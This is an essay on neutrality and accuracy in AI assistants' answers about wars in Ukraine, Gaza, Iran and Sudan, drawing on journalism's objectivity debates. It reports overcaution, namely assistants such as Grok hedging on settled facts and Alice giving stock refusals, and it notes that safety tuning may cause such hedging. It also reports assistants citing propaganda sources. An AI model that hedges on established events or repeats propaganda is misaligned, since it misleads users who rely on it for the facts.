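# Neutrality and Accuracy in What AI Assistants Say About Ongoing Wars

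## How an AI assistant comes to answer a question about a war

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek are chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever passage they receive. Most assistants can also search the web before they answer. People ask them who started a war that is still under way, who hit a hospital, how many have died, and whether the killing is genocide. An assistant's makers usually want it to avoid taking sides, and its users want to know what happened. One answer can often satisfy both. When it can't, people disagree about what the assistant should do, much as journalists have long disagreed about what it means for a reporter to be objective.

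In research published in January 2026, Ihor Samokhodskyi, founder of the auditing project Policy Genome, asked six AI assistants who "provoked" the war in Ukraine. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, replied that the matter is "highly contentious and depends on one's perspective", according to Nilsson-Julien's *Russia's war in Ukraine*. Six months later, the staff of Russia Matters, a Harvard project on relations between the United States and Russia, asked five assistants to name the one leader or country that started the war. The French assistant Mistral replied "Vladimir Putin (Russia)". According to Russia Matters' *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026), Claude also named Russia, because Putin ordered the invasion of February 2022, and added that the UN General Assembly and most governments had condemned it.

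Grok's answer sounds more neutral than the other two but is less accurate. Russian forces invaded on 24 February 2022 on Putin's order, and that does not depend on anyone's perspective. In fairness to Grok, "provoked" is a slanted word that invites discussion of causes, and scholars do disagree about how much NATO's expansion influenced Putin's decision. But an answer that blurs why Russia invaded with who invaded leaves the reader thinking that both are in doubt, which journalists call false balance.

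Accuracy means saying what the evidence supports, with the confidence it supports. Neutrality means not favouring a party to a dispute in content, emphasis or wording. Evenhandedness means treating opposing views with equal care and effort, though the verdicts may differ. The easiest way to check for evenhandedness is to ask the same question about another war. The present war in Iran began with joint American and Israeli strikes in February 2026. An assistant that answers "Russia" when asked who started the war in Ukraine, but "it depends" when asked about Iran, is using two standards, even if each reply sounds reasonable alone. The attackers gave reasons in both cases, and an evenhanded answer attributes those reasons to them. In Sudan, the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) each accuse the other of firing first in April 2023, so the same care leads to a less definite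 answer.

The audience for such answers is still small but growing quickly. The Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at Oxford, drew on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. One chapter of its report, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), found that 10% used assistants for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The share was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% of respondents called AI their main source of news. These figures cover all news, not just news about wars.

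Among people who use AI assistants for news, 42% ask follow-up questions and a third ask whether a source is reliable, leaving the assistant to make a judgement that readers once made themselves. In the 27 markets where the institute asked, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from an assistant to the original source. About 9% of people in those markets use assistants for news, so fewer than half of those users say they click through regularly.

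### What shapes the answer

An AI assistant's answer to a question about a war depends mostly on the text its model learned from, the later training that rewarded some kinds of answer over others, and the pages that a web search returns.

In the first training stage, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the right fragment more likely next time. Over trillions of words, it learns facts, arguments and turns of phrase, and frequently repeated ones affect it most. It does not store each claim with its source, so it can treat a court's finding and a ministry's press release in much the same way. The training text also stops at some date, so a model whose training data ended in January 2026 contains nothing about the present war in Iran.

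The mix of training text differs from one language to another, and a model's answers may differ too. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had three models rate twenty statements about the Ukraine war in 112 languages, with half of the statements framed Russia's way and half Ukraine's. On a scale from -100 (full agreement with the Ukrainian side) to 100 (full agreement with the Russian), the average was about -70 in Ukrainian and -45 in Russian. Chupilkin proposes that each side's messaging spreads through many languages, enters the training text and reappears in answers, but the study did not trace any particular narrative along that route. Other causes are possible. The lean was weakest in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little written material online, and a model that only partly understands a statement may simply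 rate it closer to the middle of the scale.

After this first stage, a model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, a company trains it again on what a good answer looks like. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the classic method in 2022. Contractors write sample answers for the model to imitate, then rank several of its own answers to the same request. A second model learns to predict those rankings, and the developers adjust the first model towards answers that the second would score highly. Companies have since varied the method, but the assistant still learns to give the kinds of answers that its graders, human or automated, rate highly.

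If graders prefer caution on political topics, a model can also become cautious on questions that only sound political, such as who invaded whom. Samokhodskyi (2026) suspects something similar in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, which warns of "safety tuning" that creates uncertainty around established events. This is plausible, but the audit cannot show it. Its statement of purpose, in Samokhodskyi's *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, rules out any attempt to "infer causality". A hedged answer could equally come from the training text, which includes thirty years of argument about NATO.

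Unlike training, search gives the model new text to use when it answers a question. The assistant turns the user's question into one or more queries, a search engine returns pages, and the software places text from those pages alongside the question. The model then writes its answer using both. This lets an assistant keep up with a war. When Russia Matters ran its test on 21 July 2026, both Claude and the Russian assistant Alice put Russia's net gains at roughly 15 square miles over the four weeks to mid-July, a figure too recent to have come from training.

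The same mechanism can bring poor or irrelevant pages into an answer. When asked which countries benefit from the war, the Ukrainian assistant Lapathoniia replied that the United States and the European Union do, "according to the information provided in the Quora article". Quora is a website where anyone can answer other people's questions. Lapathoniia also mentioned an article about Afghanistan's military economy and said that the other material was irrelevant or concerned China and the Balkans. Most assistants show fewer traces of the search in their answers. Researchers quoted in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) also found assistants citing Russian propaganda from outlets under EU sanctions.

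It is hard to tell from the outside which of the three influences produced a given sentence, as Alice's answers show. Samokhodskyi reports that Alice blames Ukraine and the West when asked in Russian who started the war. In the July test, it first replied in Russian that there are topics on which it could be mistaken and that silence was best. When told to respond in English, it answered "Russia". It then answered two more questions about responsibility with the same sentence about silence, which looks more like a stock refusal than something a model would write anew each time.

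### Five kinds of question

What counts as a good answer depends on what kind of claim the user asks for. Questions about wars fall roughly into five kinds.

Some questions about a war concern an established event, such as "Did Ukraine stage the massacre at Bucha?" It did not. Russian troops killed civilians there in the spring of 2022. This is a settled claim, meaning one that independent evidence has established even if a party to the war still denies it. An answer may report the denial, but the denial does not make the claim unsettled.

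Other questions of fact are open because there is not yet enough evidence to answer them. On 6 December 2026 a British maritime agency reported that something had struck a tanker anchored off Khor Fakkan, in the United Arab Emirates. In its notice, as given in ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), the agency described the object only as "an unknown projectile" and did not say who had fired it. An assistant could mention that Iran is an obvious suspect, because it regularly claims attacks on shipping in the area, but could not yet name Iran as the attacker.

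Numbers need separate treatment because a figure can look settled when it isn't. Alice's answer on who was winning in July cited two estimates of territory gained. The Ukrainian mapping group DeepState estimated that Russia gained about 15 square miles between 16 June and 14 July, while *The Economist* estimated that Ukraine gained about 19 in the 30 days before 13 July. Either figure would have sounded precise if quoted alone, but the two cover nearly the same period and differ even on which army was advancing.

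An assistant also has to decide which labels to use, and some of these are legal terms or loaded ones. "Is it a war or a special military operation?" was the easy case in the July test, and all five assistants chose "war". Alice gave the best reason, which was that an armed conflict between two states exists because of the fighting on the ground, whatever either government calls it. Harder labels have legal definitions with several parts, some of them about intent. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman calls the American naval blockade "a crime against humanity", but courts apply that term by stated tests, and his statement doesn't show that the blockade meets them. The same is true when any government, including those of Ukraine, Israel and the United States, uses "terrorist" or "genocide".

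The last category is moral and political judgements, such as whether Western governments should keep arming Ukraine. Evidence can inform these judgements but not settle them, because people who agree on every fact may still weigh lives, territory and precedent differently. Samokhodskyi strongly criticises hedging on facts but accepts that assistants should stay neutral on genuinely contested political questions.

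Real questions can mix fact and judgment. Russia Matters asked who bears responsibility for the war's continuation. Claude's reply put primary responsibility on Russia, which could withdraw at any time, and then set out opposing views of Western aid. DeepSeek's blamed both Russia and Ukraine, and Mistral's blamed Russia "for escalating", Ukraine "for resisting" and the West for its military aid. (The project's summary wrongly lists Mistral as blaming Russia alone.) The answers differ over what "responsibility" means and whether a country that defends itself shares in it, but none gets an event wrong. Dating the war also requires a judgment about what counts as its start. Lapathoniia dated it to 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, and the other four dated it to 2022, though all five answers mentioned both years. These answers come from a single round of questions put to free accounts in one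 afternoon or less, so they illustrate the sorts of answer people get but are weak evidence of how often they get them.

### Why a live war is harder

Four wars remained unresolved in December 2026. According to *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026), Russia was striking Kyiv daily, and talks in Abu Dhabi in November had ended without a breakthrough or a date for another round. In Gaza a ceasefire had been in effect since October 2025, but Israel was still targeting Hamas militants, Hamas had not disarmed, and Israel had only just agreed to admit the first international troops, according to Naharnet's *Trump meets 'Board of Peace' on Gaza plan* (2026). The United States and Iran were still exchanging strikes despite a memorandum signed in June, and talks had stalled. In Sudan, the Rapid Support Forces had taken the city of El-Fasher in late 2025 after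 an 18-month siege, according to Arab News' *Humanitarian disaster looms in Sudan as Rapid Support Forces encircle El-Obeid* (2026). The army won back the highway from Khartoum to El-Obeid in July, and by late November one commentator thought the war was beginning to end (Al-Ghwell, 2026, *En Nahud and the beginning of the end of Sudan’s war*).

When an assistant answers a question about a war long past, it can draw on opened archives, court judgments and decades of historians correcting one another. During a war, the people who would do that work often cannot reach the place. For the first two years of the Gaza war, Israel let foreign reporters in only on visits escorted by its army. Where outsiders cannot look, the armies become the source. In June 2026, Sudan's army announced that it had captured a rebel stronghold in Blue Nile state, while the RSF militia announced gains in North Darfur.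 allAfrica's *Sudanese Armed Forces Claim Gains in Blue Nile As RSF Take Furuawiya* (2026) could do little more than relay both claims. Two months later, Hendawi (2026) published *Sudan's RSF says it captured key town*, a headline that attributes the claim to the RSF. An assistant that condenses the article to "the RSF captured the town" presents a militia's announcement as fact.

The parties also hold much of the physical evidence, and they release it when it suits them. An American F-16 went down over the Strait of Hormuz on Friday 4 December 2026. Unnamed sources first told ABC News that friendly fire had probably brought it down. On Sunday, US Central Command gave a preliminary assessment of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft and said a full investigation was continuing. On Monday, Iran's spokesman declined to take credit. An admission that embarrasses the side making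 it is stronger evidence than a boast, and here Iran agreed with it. By Monday, an assistant therefore had good grounds for saying "probably friendly fire, by the Americans' own preliminary account", which would have been a guess on Friday.

Such questions can be settled over time. When a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, rival accounts circulated at once. More than a decade later, in Samokhodskyi's audit, Grok could report Russia's denials and explain that international investigators had found no evidence for them.

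The Reuters Institute found that in Britain, Google's AI-written summaries did not appear for searches about the very latest news of the Iran war, but did appear for searches about the background. This keeps the summaries out of the first hours, when reports are confused. It helps less with a question like "who started it?", which counts as background even though the warring sides still dispute the answer.

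## What journalists have argued about objectivity, moral clarity and war

Journalists faced these difficulties before AI assistants did and have argued for a century about how to handle them. Part of the argument comes from confusion about the word "objectivity", which some journalists use to mean a way of checking facts and others use to mean a way of sounding impartial.

### Objectivity as a method

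Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who had written propaganda leaflets for the US Army in 1918, thought that newspapers had taught the public very little about the First World War. In *Liberty and the News* (1920), he pointed out that nobody had seen the war as a whole. Soldiers saw their own trenches. Correspondents sometimes saw a battlefield after the fighting, but their daily reports repeated what officers at press headquarters told them, minus whatever the censors removed. News from revolutionary Russia was worse. Lippmann thought no court would accept any of it as evidence, even in a dispute over who owned a donkey, because Lenin and his enemies controlled all of it between them.

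In the same year, Lippmann and a colleague, Charles Merz, compared three years of *New York Times* reports on the Russian Revolution with events that nobody disputed any longer, such as the Bolsheviks' taking and keeping power. The paper had reported at least 91 times that the Bolshevik government was close to collapse. The journalist Wesley Lowery describes the study in a 2023 Columbia Journalism Review essay that borrows its title, *A Test of the News*. Lippmann and Merz blamed the failure mainly on wishful thinking. Reporters and editors wanted to win the war and stop Bolshevism, so they believed the State Department, the émigrés and the official news services that told them what they hoped to hear. According to The Nation's *Lippmann and the News*, Lippmann did not see government pressure or corporate ownership as the main threat to accurate reporting.

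Since sincere people could make such serious errors, Lippmann did not think sincerity was enough. He wanted reporters to work as scientists do, above all by "ascribing no more credibility to a statement than it warrants". He thought every item should state whether it came from a reporter, a news agency or a press bureau, because propagandists like to disguise where a story starts. His example was an imaginary state, Belgravia, which plants false atrocity stories and makes them appear to come from Geneva or Amsterdam. He also wanted reporters to use words strictly, since terms like "Bolshevism" and "patriotism" had come to mean almost anything, and to serve no cause, "no matter how good". A reader who cannot check a report can at least notice whether its writer admits to having seen only part of the event.

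Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel revived the idea of objectivity as a method in *The Elements of Journalism* (2001), which became a standard textbook. They call journalism a discipline of verification and give it five rules: add nothing that was not there, never deceive the audience, be as open as possible about methods and motives, rely on your own original reporting, and be humble about what you know. None of these rules requires a reporter to have no opinions. In *Journalism's Essential Value* (2023), A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the *New York Times*, quotes Rosenstiel's later summary of what Lippmann's generation wanted from journalists: "Their methods of reporting had to be objective because they never could be." A reporter who follows such a method may well reach a conclusion that one side hates.

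The other meaning is older and began partly as a business practice. The Associated Press, which New York newspapers founded in 1846, sent out bare facts so that papers of every party could print them and add their own slant. In a 1911 textbook, Charles Ross of the University of Missouri told students that news writing was objective in that the writer did not editorialise, and added that no paper could risk offending a large group of readers. Over time many reporters came to treat a cool, impersonal tone as the mark of objective work. But a reporter can use that tone for a claim that has no evidence behind it. In 1919 a reporter could write that officials expected the Bolshevik government to fall within weeks, and readers could not have told from the tone whether the prediction had any basis. Kovach and Rosenstiel therefore treat the neutral voice as a useful device, not as a principle of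 journalism.

### Quoting both sides as protection

Around 1970, the sociologist Gaye Tuchman observed how reporters in a metropolitan newsroom tried to be objective. In *A objectividade como ritual estratégico* ("Objectivity as Strategic Ritual" in the English original), Tuchman (1972) concluded that much of what they did protected them from the risks of the job, which included libel suits and angry editors. She used "ritual" to mean a routine that has little bearing on its supposed purpose. She compared a reporter who answers criticism by invoking objectivity to a peasant who wears garlic to keep off evil spirits.

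In her main example, a US senator announces that the Soviet Union has pulled ahead in developing a certain missile. The reporter can't check this before the paper goes to press, and may never be able to. But the reporter can establish that the senator said it, which the newsroom counts as a fact even if the claim is false. Printing that alone would look like favouring the senator's party, so the reporter telephones the Secretary of Defense, who says the claim is untrue. The reporter can't verify that either. The article now carries both statements, the paper can say it took no side, and readers are supposed to work out who is telling the truth. Over the next few days, a committee chairman, the leader of a peace group and a presidential spokesman add their own claims. Readers then have five claims and know no more about the missile than before.

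Tuchman doubted that readers weigh competing claims. The claims appear equally credible, so readers can pick the one they already liked. Accusations also go nearer the top of a story than denials because they make better news, a habit that Senator Joseph McCarthy exploited skilfully in the 1950s. Reporters can also use quotations to express their own opinions indirectly. Tuchman watched one reporter question a priest who had just met a federal prosecutor about the killing of Black students in Orangeburg, South Carolina. The reporter kept asking until the priest called the prosecutor rude, and later explained that this avoided having to write it in the reporter's own voice.

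A newsroom has to treat some things as known, or it can't report anything. Attributing every detail becomes absurd, as in Tuchman's example of a society notice in which Robert Jones and his alleged wife give what they describe as a cocktail party at their supposed home.

Quoting both sides can still be right. If a reporter has tried and failed to verify a claim, printing the claim and the denial, with names attached, accurately reports what is known. Asking the accused for a reply is also part of checking. Quoting both sides does harm when the reporter could have found out the answer and did not try, or found it out and used the quotations to conceal it. Psychologists have since run experiments on how such pairing misleads readers. Grok's remark that who provoked the war in Ukraine "depends on one's perspective" has the same form, though the wording alone does not show that self-protection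 explains it.

### The case for moral clarity

Lowery won a Pulitzer Prize as part of a *Washington Post* team that reported on police shootings. He argued for moral clarity in the *New York Times* in 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The extract reprinted in Pixel Envy's *A Reckoning Over Objectivity, Led by Black Journalists* is milder than its reputation. Lowery wants journalists to stop promising that they will never betray a personal bias, and to promise instead to be accurate, to seek out people they are inclined to disagree with, and to question people they agree with just as hard. For the sake of moral clarity, he also wants them to stop "reflexively hiding behind euphemisms". His examples are American, such as "officer-involved shooting" for cases in which police shot someone. The equivalent in war reporting is writing that an apartment block "came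 under fire" when investigators already know whose missile hit it.

Several critics accused Lowery of wanting to abolish standards. He replied in the Columbia Journalism Review that no one of consequence has attacked verification, and that the complaint is about newsrooms that praise it but don't do it. He proposes six practices: rigour, fairness, context, transparency, nuance and clarity. To be fair, he says, a paper must give every interested party a full, good-faith hearing, but it need not print every assertion. Nuance means admitting what is unknown or unknowable, and clarity means using direct language once the weight of the evidence is plain. He also argues that no single reporter sees a whole event, so an accurate picture needs contributions from reporters of many backgrounds.

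Lowery also complains that employers have used objectivity to police their staff. The Associated Press dismissed the reporter Morris Watson in 1935 and said his work was not objective, but the National Labor Relations Board and the Supreme Court found that the real reason was his work for a trade union. Even Lippmann fell short of the method he recommended when he used his newspaper column during the Second World War to spread racist misinformation about Japanese Americans.

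Masha Gessen, a writer for *The New Yorker*, goes further than Lowery. At a panel at Columbia University in 2022, Gessen described writing a 7,000-word account of Russian atrocities in the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv. The editors wanted to add a few lines of denial from Russian officials. Gessen told them that the denial would have "contaminated" the story and given the Russian government "a platform to lie", and won the argument. Kennedy's *At Columbia, clashing views over the value and even the meaning of objectivity* reports this account and Gessen's view that moral clarity would be a better ideal than objectivity. According to Columbia Magazine's *Is Objectivity in Journalism Even Possible?*, Gessen called objectivity a style that had helped "to normalize things that ought not be normalized".

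Gessen had strong grounds for leaving out the denial, having documented the destruction in Kharkiv with a photographer. But Gessen also told the panel that the editors would have insisted on including it on any other topic. If the evidence justified the omission, equally strong evidence would justify omitting a denial from Kyiv, Washington or the Israeli army. But if the editors agreed to omit it because they and their readers had already taken Ukraine's side, they were not applying a standard. They could also have printed the denial with the evidence against it, as Grok did for the downing of flight MH17. This would have taken a sentence or two and shown readers who met the denial elsewhere what was wrong with it.

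Two historians on the panel defended the older ideal. David Greenberg of Rutgers University described objectivity as an attempt to identify and correct for one's own biases, and said a country needs news organisations that make this attempt alongside others that openly campaign. Andie Tucher of Columbia said false and partisan stories had filled the American press in the early twentieth century, and newspapers adopted objectivity to stamp them out. In the Columbia Journalism Review's account, the journalist Lewis Raven Wallace answered that the public has stopped trusting the established press anyway. Wallace had worked in public radio, where colleagues wondered whether two stories about Donald Trump's lies required a third about something good he had done. Greenberg's definition doesn't require that third story, because journalists can correct for their own biases without balancing critical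 stories with favourable ones.

### Independence, and the danger of deciding too early

Sulzberger prefers the word "independence" because he thinks the fight over "objectivity" has made that word a distraction. In his view, an independent reporter states the facts plainly when the evidence is overwhelming, even if they favour one side. More often, the facts are unclear or people reasonably disagree about what they mean, and the reporter should explain the uncertainty and let readers judge. Sulzberger agrees with much of what critics of false balance say. He writes that newspapers kept quoting outlying scientists about climate change long after the question was settled, partly because quoting each side was a quick way to look fair on deadline, a point similar to Tuchman's. But he believes that newsrooms have largely reformed, and that the greater danger now is "one-sideism", in which reporters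 close their minds to facts that would embarrass the side they think righteous.

Sulzberger has no doubt that Russia invaded Ukraine without provocation and that its troops committed atrocities there. The *Times* also reported that Ukrainian forces appeared to have used cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. He calls these weapons internationally banned, though the ban binds only states that have joined the treaty, and neither Ukraine nor Russia has. Russia has also used them far more than Ukraine. He is still right that reporting a Ukrainian violation doesn't imply that the two countries are equally guilty, and that leaving it out would misinform everyone, including Ukrainians.

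In another of his examples, four young sisters in a camp for Rohingya refugees from Myanmar told a *Times* reporter that soldiers had burned their home, killed their mother and taken their father away. After several more days of reporting, she found that little of it was true. Aid groups had limited attention, and they gave more of it to orphans. Soldiers really had murdered and raped Rohingya in large numbers, and the reporter worried that invented stories help Myanmar's government to dismiss the real ones. In Venezuela, foreign leaders blamed Nicolás Maduro's security forces for burning an aid convoy, until video footage suggested that an opposition protester's petrol bomb had probably started the fire. Both cases are reasons to check a claim just as strictly when it fits the larger truth.

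In March 2024, five months into the war in Gaza, Sulzberger defended the same position in a lecture at Oxford (Sulzberger 2024, *Full text of A. G. Sulzberger's 2024 Reuters Memorial Lecture*). The *Times* had documented the killings, sexual assaults and kidnappings that Hamas carried out on 7 October 2023. It had also exposed Israel's wide use of 2,000-pound bombs in Gaza and shown that Israeli officials ignored detailed warnings of the attack. Sulzberger once watched from his office as protesters accused the paper of anti-Palestinian bias beneath a billboard that accused it of anti-Israel bias. He does not conclude from criticism on both sides that the truth lies in the middle or that the paper must be doing something right, and an AI company that receives complaints from both sides can't conclude this either.

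Sulzberger admits in the lecture that early in the war the *Times* published a headline that relied too heavily on Hamas's claim that Israel had caused a deadly explosion at a hospital in Gaza City. Editors changed it within hours and later published a note explaining the error. A newsroom committed to independence can still rush, but the *Times* had a procedure for correcting the mistake publicly. Sulzberger thinks reporters who want to be on "the right side of history" are in greater danger of getting the story wrong. They can't know as events unfold what later generations will think right, and they are tempted to exaggerate facts that might help bring about the outcome they think is right.

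Other critics say that moral clarity as an ideal makes such mistakes more likely. *Journalists Abandoning 'Objectivity' for 'Moral Clarity' Really Just Want To Call People Immoral*, published in Reason, objected to Lowery's remark that racism is a matter of "word and deed" on the grounds that people dispute which deeds count. They disagree, for example, about whether a policy that leaves one group worse off is racist regardless of intent. The article also predicted that reporters would be careless with claims from people they sympathised with and unfair to people they disliked. Lippmann and Merz had found roughly that in 1920, in a newspaper that prided itself on impartiality. Rosenstiel, who admired much of Lowery's essay, worried that colleagues would read it as permission to treat anything they passionately believed as a kind of truth.

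According to The American Conservative, the commentator Andrew Sullivan then accused Lowery of giving up moral complexity and helping to build a creed that tolerates no dissent, and Gessen replied in *The New Yorker* that Sullivan had set up a false antithesis. National Review has since made a similar charge against journalists who follow the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates. Lowery's six practices don't deserve this charge, since they begin with rigour and require a hearing for everyone. The slogan is easier to misuse than the practices, however, because a person can feel morally clear about an event within minutes of hearing about it. Lowery does not say how much evidence a finding needs before it can be stated without qualification, and Sulzberger's test, that the facts be "beyond reasonable dispute", is not much more exact.

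### Attachment in Bosnia

War correspondents had debated much of this in the 1990s. Martin Bell, who covered the Bosnian war for the BBC and was wounded by shrapnel in Sarajevo in 1992, came to believe that the detached style he had been trained in did not fit what he was seeing. He proposed instead a "journalism of attachment", which "cares as well as knows" and "will not stand neutrally between good and evil, right and wrong". Bell denied that this meant backing one people against another. He meant attachment to the victims, and to the idea that reporting has consequences for which reporters are partly responsible.

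Christiane Amanpour, who reported the same war for CNN, also argues that journalists should be "truthful, not neutral". She says objectivity means giving every side a fair hearing but not treating them all as equal, and that Bosnia taught her never to equate the victim with the aggressor. In 1994, speaking live from Sarajevo, she told President Clinton that his government's changes of policy on Bosnia were setting a dangerous precedent.

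These reporters were right on the largest question. A report that blamed all sides equally would have been false balance, though Western politicians often described the war in roughly those terms, as a product of ancient hatreds. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered some 8,000 Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica, and an international tribunal later convicted the Serbs' political leader, Radovan Karadžić, and their general, Ratko Mladić, of genocide.

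Mick Hume, a British magazine editor, argued in a 1997 pamphlet, *Whose War Is It Anyway?*, that the attached reporters had turned a civil war into a story of good against evil and then overlooked whatever didn't fit, including crimes against Serbs. In 1998 the same tribunal convicted three men for their part in the murder and torture of Serb prisoners at Čelebići, a camp run by Bosnian Muslims and Croats. In Sarajevo, where much of the foreign press was based, soldiers from a Bosnian army brigade murdered Serb civilians and threw bodies into a ravine called Kazani. The *New York Times* did not publish a detailed account of those killings until 1997.

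Sympathy is one possible reason for the delay. Another is that most foreign reporters lived in the besieged city, under Serb shelling, and depended on its government for access. Hume's own record on accuracy is also open to question. His magazine accused British television journalists of misrepresenting a Serb-run camp at Trnopolje, and their employer, ITN, sued for libel and won in 2000.

Whether it is accurate to give both sides' accounts can depend on when the report is published. On 5 February 1994 a mortar shell killed more than 60 people in Sarajevo's Markale market. United Nations investigators could not at first establish who had fired it, and Serb leaders accused the Bosnian army of shelling its own people. In 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found, by a majority, that the shell had come from Serb-held territory. A reporter who blamed the Serbs on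 the first evening was right but could not have shown it. Giving both versions that evening was accurate because the question was still open, but repeating the same article ten years later would have been false balance.

### Who may call a moral question closed

Most of these journalists agree about the daily work. Lowery, Sulzberger, Kovach and Rosenstiel all want reporters to check what they are told, say where it came from, listen to people they dislike, and state a clear finding without euphemism. Amanpour's rule is consistent with this. Gessen cites Ida B. Wells, the Black American journalist who exposed lynching in the 1890s, as proof that great reporting need not be objective. The Centre for Free Expression's *What Ida B. Wells can teach journalists about the value of objectivity* (2023) uses her to argue the opposite. Wells campaigned openly against lynching, but she also investigated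 case after case and found that in two-thirds of them nobody had accused the victim of rape, the usual excuse for the killings. For a later pamphlet, she and other activists hired a detective to find out what the murdered men had and had not done.

The philosopher Stephen Ward, whose work the same article draws on, compares impartial inquiry to the work of a judge, who can rule for one side and still be impartial if the ruling comes after the hearing. This comparison resolves much of the dispute between objectivity and moral clarity, at least over facts, because a journalist can use objective methods to weigh the evidence and then state the conclusion plainly.

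The comparison helps less with moral questions, because there the parties disagree about who the judge is. Bell relied on the individual reporter's sense of right and wrong, which is risky in a war because people on each side have consciences too. A Russian correspondent in Donetsk may sincerely care about civilians killed by Ukrainian shells. Those deaths are real, but the correspondent's concern for the victims doesn't justify the invasion. Lowery wants news organisations to declare their values openly, including democracy and the equal treatment of all people. Sulzberger leaves the matter to society. He writes that some principles are settled, such as that racism is wrong and that people should not be tortured, and that reporters should treat seriously contested political questions as open. *Still Manufacturing Consent*, a reply in The American Conservative, finds Lippmann more persuasive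 than Sulzberger, arguing that journalism should be judged by its truthfulness rather than its virtue. But an editor committed to truthfulness would still have to decide whether to call a massacre wrong.

Deferring to society is hard even on a question from Sulzberger's own list. He would leave open which methods of coercion are acceptable in a war zone, but governments settled that long ago for prisoners of war. The Third Geneva Convention of 1949, which virtually every state has joined, forbids any form of coercion to get information from them. Some governments have since acted as if the question were open, and a newspaper that followed their lead would be reporting a breach of the rule as a debate about it. Law doesn't cover all of morality, but a rule that the warring parties have accepted gives a reporter a firmer basis than personal conscience or the current political debate.

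### What carries over to an AI assistant

An AI assistant can't follow Kovach and Rosenstiel's fourth rule, because it has no reporting of its own to rely on. The nearest substitute is to trace each claim to whoever had first-hand knowledge and count those sources instead of the articles that repeat them. Five news stories based on one ministry's statement count as one source. An assistant can use Lippmann's labels almost unchanged, telling the user that a figure comes from the Israeli army, from Gaza's health ministry or from a named group's satellite images. His test of an honest observer applies more strongly to an assistant than to a correspondent, who may have seen part of the event. The assistant saw none of it and should not write as if it had.

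For the same reason, Bell's case for attachment mostly doesn't apply to AI assistants. He had been in the streets he described, so viewers could learn something from his anger about what he had found there. An assistant that adopts an angry tone is only repeating someone else's anger. It can instead quote the witness by name, so the user hears the anger from the person entitled to it. Amanpour's refusal to equate unequal things still applies, because it depends on the evidence and not on having been there.

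Assistants also serve readers on every side of a war, much as the Associated Press served papers of every party. The agency could send out bare claims and leave the conclusions to its clients' editors, but no editor reviews an assistant's answer before the user reads it, and few users open its sources. If an assistant only lists the Russian and Ukrainian governments' claims, users have to work out who is right, as Tuchman's readers did with the missile claims. When the evidence supports a finding, the assistant should state it, and state the same finding to users in Moscow and Kyiv. Gessen's solution of leaving out the denial works badly for assistants, because many people ask after hearing the denial and want to know whether to believe it.

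Sulzberger's warning about haste matters even more when an assistant is answering. The *Times* could change its hospital headline within hours and publish a note that readers might see. A user who asked an assistant about the hospital that first evening has probably closed the conversation and will not receive a correction. This is a reason for assistants to be careful with unsettled claims, but not to hedge on settled ones, because hedging on those also leaves the user with a false impression that nobody will correct.

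Greenberg's mixed system and Lowery's mosaic both depend on newspapers having rivals that make different moral judgements. Only a handful of assistants answer a very large number of people, which strengthens the case for restraint on moral questions that remain in serious dispute. An assistant can still say that torturing prisoners in the camps of the Bosnian war was wrong, whether Serbs ran the camp or Muslims and Croats did. If a user asks whether NATO should have bombed Serb positions two years earlier than it did, the assistant should set out the arguments and let the user decide.

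## False balance: how it misleads readers and how often assistants produce it

If someone asks an AI assistant whether Ukraine staged the killings at Bucha, an answer that gives two sentences to the Ukrainian account and two to the Russian denial can mislead, even though every sentence may be true. Few readers can inspect the evidence themselves, so they treat the answer as a rough guide to it and take equal space to mean roughly equal evidence. They come away believing that investigators are divided over Bucha, when the investigators agree and the Russian government rejects their finding.

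*Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff, is the classic account of this problem in American newspaper coverage of climate change. They coded 636 articles published in four leading papers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were warming the planet and the view that natural variation could explain the warming. Another 35% reported both views but stressed the human contribution, as the main scientific assessments increasingly did. Reporters could follow the rule about quoting both sides while the coverage as a whole drifted away from the science. Maxwell Boykoff then examined coverage from 2003 to 2006 and found that American papers had largely stopped balancing the two views this way by the end of that period, which fits A. G. Sulzberger's belief that newsrooms have reformed.

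A count of articles can't show what readers believed after reading them. Psychologists have tested that separately.

### What two opposing quotations do to a reader

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether false balance misleads readers even when they know how the experts voted. In one experiment, 393 Americans each considered a statement that a panel of leading economists had voted on, and all of them saw the exact result. For example, 93% of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. Some participants saw only the voting figures. The rest also read a short comment from one economist on each side, labelled by side. In the carbon tax comments, one economist called the case for the tax "as clear as economics gets",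 and the other thought both policies ineffective.

Participants could see that the second comment came from the 2%. Those who read both comments still perceived less agreement on the panel than those who saw only the figures, and they were less inclined to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. This happened on the two statements that nearly all the economists accepted. The comments made little difference on two others, about robots and the minimum wage, on which the panel was split.

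The effect was modest. On one measure, in which participants predicted how many of 20 more economists would accept the statement, the result could have been chance. Koehler also ran three versions of an experiment with film reviews, in which about 800 people estimated a film's average score from a tally of its good, mixed and bad reviews. In the version with the strongest effect, adding extracts from the best and worst reviews lowered the average estimate for acclaimed films from about 89 out of 100 to 84, and left mediocre films at about 54. Participants in that version had to rate each extract first, so they couldn't skim it. Ordinary articles may mislead people more than these experiments did, because quotations usually hold a reader's attention better than background figures do, but this is conjecture.

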